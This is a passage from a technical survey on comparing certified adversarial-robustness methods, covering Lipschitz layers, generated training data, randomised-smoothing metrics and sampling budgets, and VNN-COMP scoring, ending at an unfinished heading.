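| CPL | 236M | No | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| SLL | 236M | No | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| LiResNet, small | 5M | No | 78.7% | 64.4% |
| LiResNet, large | 49M | No | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| LiResNet, large | 49M | Yes | 82.1% | 70.1% |
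| CHORD LiResNet | about 83M | No | – | 69.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet | about 83M | Yes | 87.0% | 78.1% |

SLL has the highest score of the first five networks, but its size may explain much of its lead. When SLL layers replaced the LiResNet layers in the 49-million-parameter architecture, certified accuracy was only 59.5%. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* concludes that SLL's published score comes mainly from its many parameters. However, a competing group ran that test. CPL also scores lower than SLL at the same size, so size probably doesn't explain all of SLL's lead.

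LiResNet is clearer evidence for a better design. An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which can be far too large. For g(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5 although the block halves every distance. LiResNet uses a single convolution for g, so the whole block is also a convolution and the power method can estimate its Lipschitz constant closely.

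In the paper's comparison, every network had 256 channels and was trained with the same loss. With six blocks, certified accuracy was 64.0% for a plain convolutional network and 65.5% for LiResNet. With twelve, the plain network fell to 59.2% and LiResNet rose to 66.3%. The new block therefore helps mainly by making deeper networks trainable. The paper's new loss, which pushes away all the wrong classes at once, added only 0.1 percentage points to LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

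Such controlled tests can be hard to run. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, explains that its layers were too different from SOC and Cayley layers to use in the same architectures. It therefore reran those two methods in their own architectures, and it copied the scores of an improved SOC version whose code was not yet public.

### How much the generated images added

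Generated images raised the large LiResNet's certified accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%. The architecture stayed the same, so the 3.2-point gain is a fairly clean measure of the images' effect. The next eight points are harder to divide up because Hu, Leino and colleagues improved both the network and the images.

They report the gains one step at a time, starting from 70.0% with generated images. Eight ordinary dense layers added 3.4 points, which is at least partly an effect of size. Making the existing dense layers orthogonal added 1.1, and replacing the eight new layers with CHORD layers, which are orthogonal too, added another 1.1. Better generated images and a larger share of them added the last 2.5. This seems to give the network most of the credit, but the result changes when the real-image scores are included:

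| | Real images only | First set of generated images | Improved generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large LiResNet | 66.9% | 70.1% | – |
| CHORD LiResNet | 69.2% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The larger network is 2.3 points better on real images and 5.5 points better with the first set of generated images added. Together, the larger network and these generated images add 11.2 points to the starting 66.9%. If the network is changed first, it accounts for 2.3 of those points and the images for 8.9, but if the images are added first, the network accounts for 5.5 and the images for 5.7. There is no single right way to divide the gain, because the two changes together add more than the sum of what each adds alone.

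Both papers trained their diffusion models only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Hu, Leino and colleagues then discarded the 20% of generated images that fitted their intended labels worst, using a separate classifier whose pretraining had used 940 million other images. The 78.1% result is therefore not strictly from CIFAR-10 data alone, although with equal numbers of real and generated images, the filter raised certified accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%.

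### Extra data can change the ranking

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used generated images to train networks with four existing methods. They kept the number of images per epoch constant, with 70% of them generated, so an epoch took no more computation. Without generated images, their best GloRo network certified 65.21% and their best LOT network, which uses another kind of orthogonal layer, certified 64.53%. With generated images, the best LOT network certified more than the best GloRo network, 69.05% compared with 68.12%.

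They suggest that LOT may be the better method. The evidence is weak, because they also estimate that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change a score by 0.5 to 1 points. Their GloRo networks were also narrower than the large LiResNet, which uses GloRo too and had already reached 70.1%.

Longer training helped much more when there was extra data. On real images, training the largest LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200 changed its certified accuracy from 64.53% to 64.39%. With five million generated images, the same change raised it from 67.47% to 69.05%. A comparison at a short, fixed number of epochs would have understated the value of the extra data. The number of generated images mattered less, and one million worked almost as well as ten million.

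Training settings that suit generated images can also make the real-image baseline look weaker than it is. Altstidl and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.28 points from generated images, from 36.50% to 41.78%, for SortNet in the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. Both networks were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units to reduce overfitting. With dropout, SortNet reached 39.72% on real images, so the gain over the best real-image network is only about two points.

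The two papers explain the benefit of generated images differently. Hu, Leino and colleagues think that Lipschitz networks waste their limited capacity on unusual real images, whereas generated images are easier to classify on average. Altstidl and colleagues found the largest gains in networks that did much better on their training images than on the test set, which points to overfitting. Each explanation may be right for different networks. The same extra images can help one method more than another, so adding them to every method may change the ranking.

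### Giving every layer the same training time

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven layers in the same architecture, with the same loss and optimiser and no generated images. They trained networks of four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 2, 10 or 24 hours each on one A100 graphics card. For each layer and size, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay (which keeps weights small) and chose the best on a held-out tenth of the training images.

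*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* fixes the training time instead of the number of epochs because the layers differ so much in speed. In two hours, a network with 25 million parameters completes 522 epochs with CPL, 201 with SOC and only 11 with LOT. The table, taken from the paper's technical appendix, shows the highest certified accuracy across network sizes on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

| Layer | 2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
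|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| CPL | 61.6% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 59.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| SLL | 59.8% | 61.5% | 62.8% |
| AOL | 57.9% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | 57.9% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | 58.1% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

CPL leads after two hours of training, but SOC overtakes it by ten hours. The change is greater among the largest networks, where SOC is 13 points behind CPL after two hours (46.2% against 59.1%) and slightly ahead after 24 (65.4% against 65.2%). Medium-sized networks often do best because larger ones complete fewer epochs in the same time.

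These results support the view that layer design matters, since the best and worst layers are five points apart after 24 hours of training on the same data. The results also contradict part of the published ranking, as SLL was ahead of CPL in the original papers but is more than two points behind here.

The ranking may partly reflect luck in the search for settings. After two hours, the medium SOC network certified 60.3%, the small one 53.2% and the large one 46.2%. The medium network's learning rate was 3.5 times that of the other two, so the search may have missed good settings for them. Prach and colleagues also reused the two-hour search's settings in the longer runs, which may suit some layers better than others.

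The largest LOT network didn't fit in 80 GB of memory because LOT constructs its orthogonal weights in ten steps and training has to store the intermediate results. Smaller batches don't help because this memory depends on the weights, not the number of images. The network fitted with only two steps, but its accuracy was too low to be competitive, so Prach and colleagues left it out.

They recommend CPL overall, SOC when there is plenty of computing power, and AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast. CPL was also clearly best on Imagenette, a dataset with larger images, where it reached 82.4% and SOC reached 78.4%.

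The appendix also lists published scores, including one that changes the history above. A 2022 network with SOC layers and 21 million parameters certified 67.0% without generated images. The large LiResNet's 66.9% therefore did not improve on the best published result without generated images, although its 70.1% with them was a record.

### The strongest results since 2025

LipNeXt reached 81.7% on CIFAR-10 using generated images, so the fairest comparison is with older layers that also had them. The results table in *LipNeXt* lists LOT at 76.4% with 59 million parameters, Cholesky-based layers at 76.6% with 68 million, and SLL at 76.8% with 83 million. SLL's score in this table is 11 points above its original score, with about a third of the parameters, so SLL can match much of the apparent progress made since it was published. LipNeXt leads these three networks by about five points, compared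 with 16 points over SLL's original score.

LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet may also come partly from size, since its networks there have one to two billion parameters and the main one in the earlier LiResNet paper had 86 million. But the method is part of what makes it practical to train networks this large. Many earlier designs reconstruct an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which takes a lot of computation in wide networks. LipNeXt instead multiplies the existing matrix by a small rotation, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. A comparison at equal training time would reflect this advantage better than one at equal size.

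### Unlabelled images and pretrained denoisers in smoothing

Randomised smoothing has the same problem. The leaderboard's 81% for Salman and colleagues at ℓ2 radius 0.25 comes from a version that also trains on unlabelled images. Hu, Leino and colleagues list 74.9% as the method's best score at that radius, so comparisons with Salman and colleagues need to specify the version.

Other methods use a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before a pretrained classifier labels the image. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reached 79.3% at radius 0.25 in this way, but only 35.5% at 1.0, compared with 39.6% for Salman and colleagues. *DensePure* (2022) runs the denoiser several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combines a denoiser with smoothed classifiers already trained for robustness.

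These scores benefit from the data behind the pretrained models as well as from the extra computation at test time.

### Whether extra data belongs in the comparison

Someone who needs a certified classifier has no reason to avoid training on generated images, because the certificates are just as valid and predictions take no longer. Altstidl and colleagues recommend that future papers include generated images in their benchmarks. Hu, Leino and colleagues also argue that researchers missed possible improvements because they kept testing new layers in standard setups.

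Extra data makes it easy to credit the wrong component. The main results table in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compares a network that scored 78.1% using generated images with seven older networks trained without them. SLL is 12 points behind in that table. When Hu, Leino and colleagues used the same data and changed only the type of dense layer, CHORD beat SLL by 2.5 points and ordinary dense layers by 1.1. It tied with layers based on the matrix exponential, but those took 51.2 seconds per epoch compared with CHORD's 32.4, so CHORD could complete over 50% more epochs in the same training time.

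Researchers who want to find the better layer should fix the training images and the training time on a given graphics card, but let each method use its best model size and settings. Two time budgets are better than one, because which of SOC and CPL ranks higher depends on the budget. Researchers who want the best classifier to deploy can allow any amount of data and any model size, and limit only the compute used per prediction.

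Altstidl and colleagues suggest that benchmarks separate results with and without extra data. I would split results into three tables by the data used: only the original training set, images from a generator trained only on that set, and outside data, including data used to pretrain a filter or denoiser.

LiResNet's 70.1% would go in the second table and CHORD LiResNet's 78.1% in the third because of its filter. If a network had results in more than one table, readers could also see how much of its score depends on the extra data.

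## Choosing a metric and a sampling budget for randomised smoothing

Two people can certify the same base network with randomised smoothing and publish different scores, because each has to choose a noise level σ, a number N of noisy copies per image, and a way to summarise thousands of certified radii. For years, many papers summarised them with a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), and there is now good evidence that this misled people.

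### From votes to a radius

Most papers use CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. It classifies a first set of noisy copies of the image to pick a candidate class, then classifies N new copies and counts the number k that receive that class. The lower bound on p_A is usually the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p_A at which the probability of k or more votes out of N is exactly α. Putting this bound into the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives the certified radius. If the procedure abstains, the image counts as uncertified.

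The N copies used to estimate the chosen class's probability have to be new. If the same votes were also used to choose the class, the procedure would favour classes that got more votes by chance, and the estimate would tend to be too high.

Suppose σ = 1 and the classifier assigns the candidate class to 990 of 1,000 noisy copies. The lower bound on p_A is 0.976 and the certified radius is 1.98. With 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the share is the same but the bound rises to 0.989 and the radius to 2.29. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33.

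Natural accuracy also depends on the sampling budget. Predicting a class without certifying it takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image to predict with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify. But the classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happens more often with fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Papers usually report natural accuracy as the certified accuracy at radius 0, measured with the full certification budget, so a user who predicts with fewer copies should expect slightly lower accuracy.

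### The largest radius a budget can certify

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about p_A. If all N copies receive the candidate class, the lower bound is the value of p for which pᴺ = α, which is α^(1/N). No image can therefore get a radius above

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

The table gives this cap for α = 0.001.

| N | Cap | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
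| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

The cap grows slowly with N, and α affects it even less. Raising α to 0.01 at N = 100,000 increases the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

The same formula gives the smallest budget that can certify a radius r: N = ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), rounded up. A radius of 1.0 needs 301 copies with σ = 0.5 and about 218,000 with σ = 0.25. A table with σ = 0.25 and N = 100,000 will therefore show 0% at radius 1.0 for every method, even for a constant classifier, which is robust at any radius.

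Such zeros can distort a comparison. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies with N = 10,000, which caps the radius at 1.60 when σ = 0.5. One of its baselines, a denoising classifier with σ = 0.5, certifies 11.22% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.50 and 0.00% at 1.75, where any classifier would score zero under these settings. With N = 100,000 the cap would be 1.91, and every σ = 0.5 network in another table from the same group has a positive score at 1.75.

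The cap can also expose mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50, and a natural accuracy of 57%. But with σ = 0.50 and N = 100,000 the cap is 1.91, so no input can be certified at radius 2.0. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) lists the same 19% under σ = 1.00, where the natural accuracy is 44%. Copying the original row therefore overstates the classifier's natural accuracy by 13 points.

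As with verifiers that run out of time, a dash would be clearer than a zero at every radius above the cap.

Small budgets are common because the usual one is slow. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, estimate that certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with 100,000 noisy copies each would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics card, so many papers certify only 500 images or reduce N. The effect of a small N is easy to confuse with other differences. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which the paper takes as a sign that the bound with N = 200 is conservative. But its accuracy under attack covers only inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, whereas its certified accuracy covers all inputs. The paper also uses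 the ℓ∞ norm for the attack and ℓ2 for the certificate. The gap could come from either of these differences or from the small N.

### When equal N is not equal evidence

The radius formula above uses only p_A. It assumes the worst about the runner-up class, namely that it receives all the remaining probability. With a separate upper bound p_B on the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

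which can be positive even if p_A is below one half. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2 it gives 0.29σ, where the usual formula abstains.

This gain requires the bounds for all classes to hold at once, which makes each bound looser. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show with a counterexample that dividing α by two, as some earlier work did, is not enough. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this lowers the cap at N = 100,000 from 3.81σ to about 3.64σ. Their method merges unlikely classes into groups, so it divides α by a smaller number. Two papers with the same network, σ, N and α can therefore report different scores, and the one that uses p_B will tend to do better on images with an uncertain vote.

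Some procedures have no fixed N. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the running count is checked, so sampling can stop as soon as there are enough votes to certify the desired radius. A fair report of such a method gives the average number of copies per image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies each image twice, once to choose σ and once to classify, and takes 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing with the same N.

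Other recent methods replace the network's votes with an approximation or a prediction. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once, approximates the distribution of its outputs under noise, and draws N samples from that approximation. Its confidence bound covers the error from finite sampling but not the error in the approximation. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p_A in a single pass and correct it on held-out images. Their error probability holds on average over inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for each input. Both kinds of score need a note when they are listed next to a CERTIFY score.

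The share of votes also has to be calculated over all N noisy copies, including any that are discarded. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten copies before voting. If a class receives 90% of the remaining votes, it has won only 9% of all copies, and using 0.9 in the radius formula can give a radius within which the answer changes.

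### Why papers adopted the average certified radius

A smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy at every radius, and when two classifiers are compared, their certified-accuracy curves often cross. This happened when Zhai and colleagues compared MACER with SmoothAdv, the adversarially trained classifiers of Salman and colleagues. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MACER certified more images at radii 0, 0.25 and 0.50, but fewer at 0.75 (43% compared with 47%). Zhai and colleagues therefore also reported the average certified radius (ACR), which was 0.556 for MACER and 0.538 for SmoothAdv.

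The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. With n test images, an image with certified radius r_i adds 1/n to the curve at every radius from 0 to r_i, so it adds r_i/n to the area. Summing over all the images gives the mean radius. This is useful because authors can't improve their ACR by choosing convenient radii for their table.

The average certified radius (ACR) depends heavily on the noise level σ. Zhai and colleagues' MACER networks have an ACR of 0.556 at σ = 0.25, 0.726 at 0.5 and 0.792 at 1.0, while their natural accuracy falls from 81% to 66% to 45%. Selecting by ACR alone would therefore favour the σ = 1.0 network, which misclassifies more than half of the images.

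Even at a single σ, choosing the network with the highest ACR can mean accepting lower natural accuracy. Salman and colleagues had released hundreds of networks, and Zhai and colleagues used the one with the highest ACR at each σ as their baseline. At σ = 0.5, that network has an ACR of 0.709 and a natural accuracy of 50%. A later comparison includes a SmoothAdv network with an ACR of 0.684 and a natural accuracy of 65.3%. Selecting by ACR gave up about 15 points of natural accuracy for an extra 0.025 in ACR.

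### A classifier that ignores its input

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) make that later comparison in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, where they argue that researchers should stop using the ACR. They first prove that, for any target M and any α, there is a budget N at which a classifier that always returns the same class has an ACR above M.

With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set. A classifier that always returns that class is correct on those images and gives the same answer for every noisy copy, so each of those images gets the largest radius the sampling budget allows. The ACR is therefore at least σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))/K, which grows without limit as N increases.

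The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the sampling budget, though. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, its ACR is 0.19, far below any real method. To reach 0.76, the best score in the paper, it would need more than 10⁵² noisy copies per image. So although the theorem shows that the ACR has no meaning without a budget, a constant classifier could not realistically win a ten-class comparison.

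With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary sampling budgets. Sun and colleagues consider a balanced two-class dataset with σ = 1 and α = 0.001, and compare the constant classifier with one that is always right and has p_A = 0.9 on every image.

| N | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, but the exact crossing points are not important because the differences at N = 100 and N = 200 are under 0.01. Larger budgets matter more because the constant classifier stays ahead from then on. At N = 100,000 it has an ACR of 1.91, compared with about 1.26 for the other classifier, although it is wrong on half of the images.

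Someone who needs a radius of 1.5 would have a reason to prefer the constant classifier, since it certifies half of the images at that radius and the other classifier certifies none. At radius 1.0, the constant classifier still certifies 50%, but the other certifies 100%. The ACR doesn't show that the preferable classifier depends on the radius, because very large radii on some images make up for having no certificate on others.

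### How much an easy image counts

The second argument is that the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), rises very steeply near p_A = 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. At the usual budget, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. The radius counts as zero when p_A is below one half, so a training method that raises an image's p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 does not increase ACR.

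This alone isn't a flaw in the metric, because the radius is what the certificate guarantees, and the ACR gives an extra 0.1 of radius the same weight on every image. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a small increase in p_A near 1 may be hard to achieve. Their objection holds only if training methods increased the radius on easy images at the expense of hard ones.

Sun and colleagues provide evidence that this happened. On CIFAR-10, they plotted the distribution of p_A for several published methods and for Gaussian training, the simplest method, which just trains on noisy images. The published methods have more images with p_A near 1 than Gaussian training does, but also more near 0. They also compared how strongly easy and hard images change the network's weights during training, measured by gradient size. The ratio of easy to hard is 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, the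 published method with the highest ACR. The relationship between this ratio and ACR is loose, since SmoothAdv has a higher ratio than consistency regularisation (1.00 compared with 0.78) but a lower ACR.

### How often the ACR decided a claim

Sun and colleagues surveyed smoothing papers from ICML, ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS between 2020 and 2024. They kept the 13 that propose a general-purpose method and certify it with CERTIFY. Ten of these customise the base network and claim state-of-the-art results. Eight of the ten report the ACR, and seven of those did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius, so they based their claim on the ACR alone.

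Most of the claims thus depended on how the ACR weighs one radius against another. They also depended on whose networks the authors used. Zhai and colleagues put MACER ahead of SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. Sun and colleagues used released networks where they could and retrained the rest, and they found the opposite order at all three:

| | Zhai and colleagues: MACER / SmoothAdv | Sun and colleagues: MACER / SmoothAdv |
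|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.556 / 0.538 | 0.529 / 0.544 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.726 / 0.709 | 0.680 / 0.684 |
| σ = 1.0 | 0.792 / 0.787 | 0.760 / 0.790 |

Even the result for Gaussian training rose from 0.416 to 0.486 at σ = 0.25, probably in part because Sun and colleagues trained on four noisy copies of each image per step. That change is larger than most gaps between published methods.

### Raising the ACR on purpose

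To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to produce a record ACR, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded the images with a low p_A. At σ = 0.5 this happened after 70 of 150 epochs, with a threshold of 0.4, and removed a fifth of the training set.
- They showed the remaining images to the network more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
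- They replaced each random noise vector with an adversarial one of the same length, chosen to make the network err. This gives the network something to learn from on easy images, where random noise rarely causes a mistake.

They then certified the full test set. The table shows CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
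| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Discarding and reweighting only | 0.672 | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 16.7% |
| Adversarial noise only | 0.701 | 63.4% | 49.1% | 34.5% | 22.1% |
| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

With all three changes, the ACR rose from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above CAT-RS, while natural accuracy fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. On ImageNet, this simple recipe without the reweighting achieved between 85% and 97% of the ACR gain over Gaussian training that the best published methods had reached after several years of work.

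The separate rows only partly support the explanation. At σ = 0.5, discarding and reweighting, the two changes that most obviously neglect hard images, together lowered natural accuracy by only 0.2 points and improved certified accuracy at every listed radius above zero. Most of the loss came from the adversarial noise. The results at σ = 1.0 fit Sun and colleagues' argument better, since discarding alone removed 42% of the training images and lowered natural accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

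Sun and colleagues concede that the progress at large radii is real. At radius 1.75 with σ = 0.5, Gaussian training certifies 4.8% of images and CAT-RS certifies 20.6%. A user who needs large radii is much better off with the newer methods, but one who needs small radii may be worse off, which the ACR does not show.

### Fixed radii, the best σ, or the distribution of p_A

The simplest replacement is a row of certified accuracies at several radii for each σ. It shows where curves cross, and it includes natural accuracy if the row starts at radius 0. However, authors choose the radii, and readers tend to look at the columns in bold. The row also takes N as given, so some accuracies can be zero only because N samples cannot certify a radius that large.

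Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best score over all σ at each radius for a fixed budget. This suits a user who wants the best classifier for a chosen radius, and it stops a method from looking bad only because its authors picked an unsuitable σ. But the curve mixes different classifiers, as the leaderboard's DRT scores do, and the results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* show how much this can hide. All the rows below are for CIFAR-10 with N = 10,000.

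| Classifier | Radius 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0.00% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
| Best over σ | 86.61% | 57.02% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 4.89% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

Dual smoothing chooses σ separately for each image and is a single classifier that does reasonably well at every radius, which no row with a fixed σ does. It scores lower than the "best over σ" row at four of the five radii, but the individual rows are the relevant comparison for someone who can deploy only one classifier. Even in that comparison, the σ = 0.5 classifier is ahead at the first four radii, and it scores zero at 2.00 only because that radius is larger than the maximum it can certify.

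Reporting the best score over σ doesn't solve the problem of neglected images either. In Sun and colleagues' results, the recipe they designed to exploit the ACR has the best score over σ at every listed radius above zero, although it leads by only 0.1 points at 0.75. The damage shows only at radius 0, where the recipe reaches 76.6% and Gaussian training reaches 81.3%, so a table that starts at 0.25 would omit it.

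When the sampling budget varies, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. For each value p between 0.5 and 1, it gives the share of images whose correct class has a probability of at least p under noise. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for another budget without running the network. In their example, a user with σ = 1.0 can draw only N = 100 samples, sets α = 0.01 and needs a radius of 0.5. By searching over p, the user finds that this requires a p_A of at least 0.81. For their network, 31.6% of images reach that value, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%, compared with 36.5% at the usual budget.

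For a fixed σ, this distribution contains the same information as the full curve of certified accuracy against radius, because a larger p_A always gives a larger radius. Readers can therefore convert published curves into it. The conversion can't recover values above the cap, and it is of little use for comparing networks with different σ, since the same p_A gives a radius four times as large at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25.

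It also doesn't always produce a winner. One method beats another at every budget only if its share is higher for every p from 0.5 to 1. With σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix in this sense, but no method beats Gaussian training at every budget, because Gaussian training has the highest share from p = 0.5 to about 0.65. This comparison is less misleading than a ranking by ACR, though probably less popular with authors who need a headline result.

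### What papers report now, and the missing benchmark

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 already omit the ACR from their main comparisons. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the papers by Delattre and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) all report certified accuracy by radius. The last of these uses N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. It also introduces ALM, a measure for noise that is stronger on some pixels than on others, and ALM values shouldn't share a column with ℓ2 radii. These papers are only examples, and others may well still use the ACR. It isn't clear that the distribution of p_A has caught on. Even *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the people who proposed that metric, gives its main results as certified accuracy at fixed radii.

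Even with a better metric, the networks in different smoothing papers would not be comparable. Mao and colleagues point out that these papers differ in architecture, training procedure, hyperparameters and noise distribution, much as papers on deterministic certified training did before CTBench. They call for a common library and benchmark with systematic tuning, but leave building them to future work.

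As of December 2026, nobody seems to have built a general benchmark for randomised smoothing. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) includes the method, but only for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions. The closest substitute is Sun and colleagues' comparison of seven training methods on CIFAR-10, which uses one architecture, three noise levels and one sampling budget. It mostly uses networks that the original authors released, so it removes differences in how the networks were certified but not in how they were tuned.

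Authors can make such a benchmark much easier to build by publishing, for each test image and σ, whether the candidate class was correct and the number k of the N votes it received. Anyone can then recompute the certified accuracy at any radius, the ACR and the distribution of p_A, and check the effect of a different α. For the whole CIFAR-10 test set, this data fits in a file with 10,000 short lines.

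## Comparing verifiers on fixed networks

When researchers choose their own networks, a method can score higher by producing a network that is easier to certify. If everyone receives the same trained networks, natural accuracy, training data and model size no longer vary, and only the verifiers differ. The task also changes, because a verifier can settle a question by finding either a proof or a counterexample, although only a proof adds to the network's certified accuracy.

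The main comparison of this kind is the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Many benchmarks use networks that don't process photographs, such as those that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions or predict power flows in an electricity grid.

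### Files, machines and time limits

At the first competition, in 2020, the teams ran their tools on their own hardware, which ranged from 4 to 40 processors and from 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, explain that this made the results incomparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves. Networks come in the ONNX file format, and properties are written in VNN-LIB, a language for specifying what counts as a counterexample.

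Each team picks one of three similarly priced Amazon cloud machines (roughly three dollars an hour in 2022). One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have a graphics card but fewer processors. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the machine with the newer graphics card.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. In 2026 the average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an hour for a network with 1.2 million input values. The organisers list two benchmarks with totals above the cap, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start up, from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, and adjust its time limits accordingly. Tools earn no bonus for answering before the limit.

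The participants vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the rest go into the extended track if they have at least one vote. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

### How the scoring can change the order

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer earns nothing. The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A negative total counts as zero. A tool's final score is the sum of its rescaled scores over all benchmarks.

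Suppose there are two benchmarks, one with 100 instances and one with 10, and nobody gives a wrong answer.

| | Solved, benchmark 1 | Solved, benchmark 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90 | 4 | 100 + 80 = 180 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Tool B | 80 | 5 | 88.9 + 100 = 188.9 | 88.9 + 50 = 138.9 |
| Tool C | 0 | 10 | – | 0 + 100 = 100 |

Tool A solves nine more instances than tool B overall, but B wins because each instance in the small second benchmark is worth so many points. Adding tool C halves the value of every answer on that benchmark, which puts A ahead of B although neither tool's results have changed. If a third benchmark were added on which B solved ten instances and A solved nine, B would lead again, 238.9 to 230.

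Real benchmarks differ in size even more than these. In 2026, the smallest regular benchmark had 12 instances, each worth 8.3 points to the winner, while each of the 1,080 sentence-classification instances was worth 0.09. The penalty for a wrong answer also matters more on small benchmarks. It cancels fifteen correct answers, so a single mistake on the 12-instance benchmark erases the whole score.

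Weighting benchmarks equally makes sense because the sentence classifier alone would otherwise make up almost a third of the competition. But a tool that can't read a benchmark's networks gets zero for it, so the ranking favours tools that support every benchmark. Brix and colleagues consider this a useful incentive, though they worry that it deters new teams.

### The results of 2026

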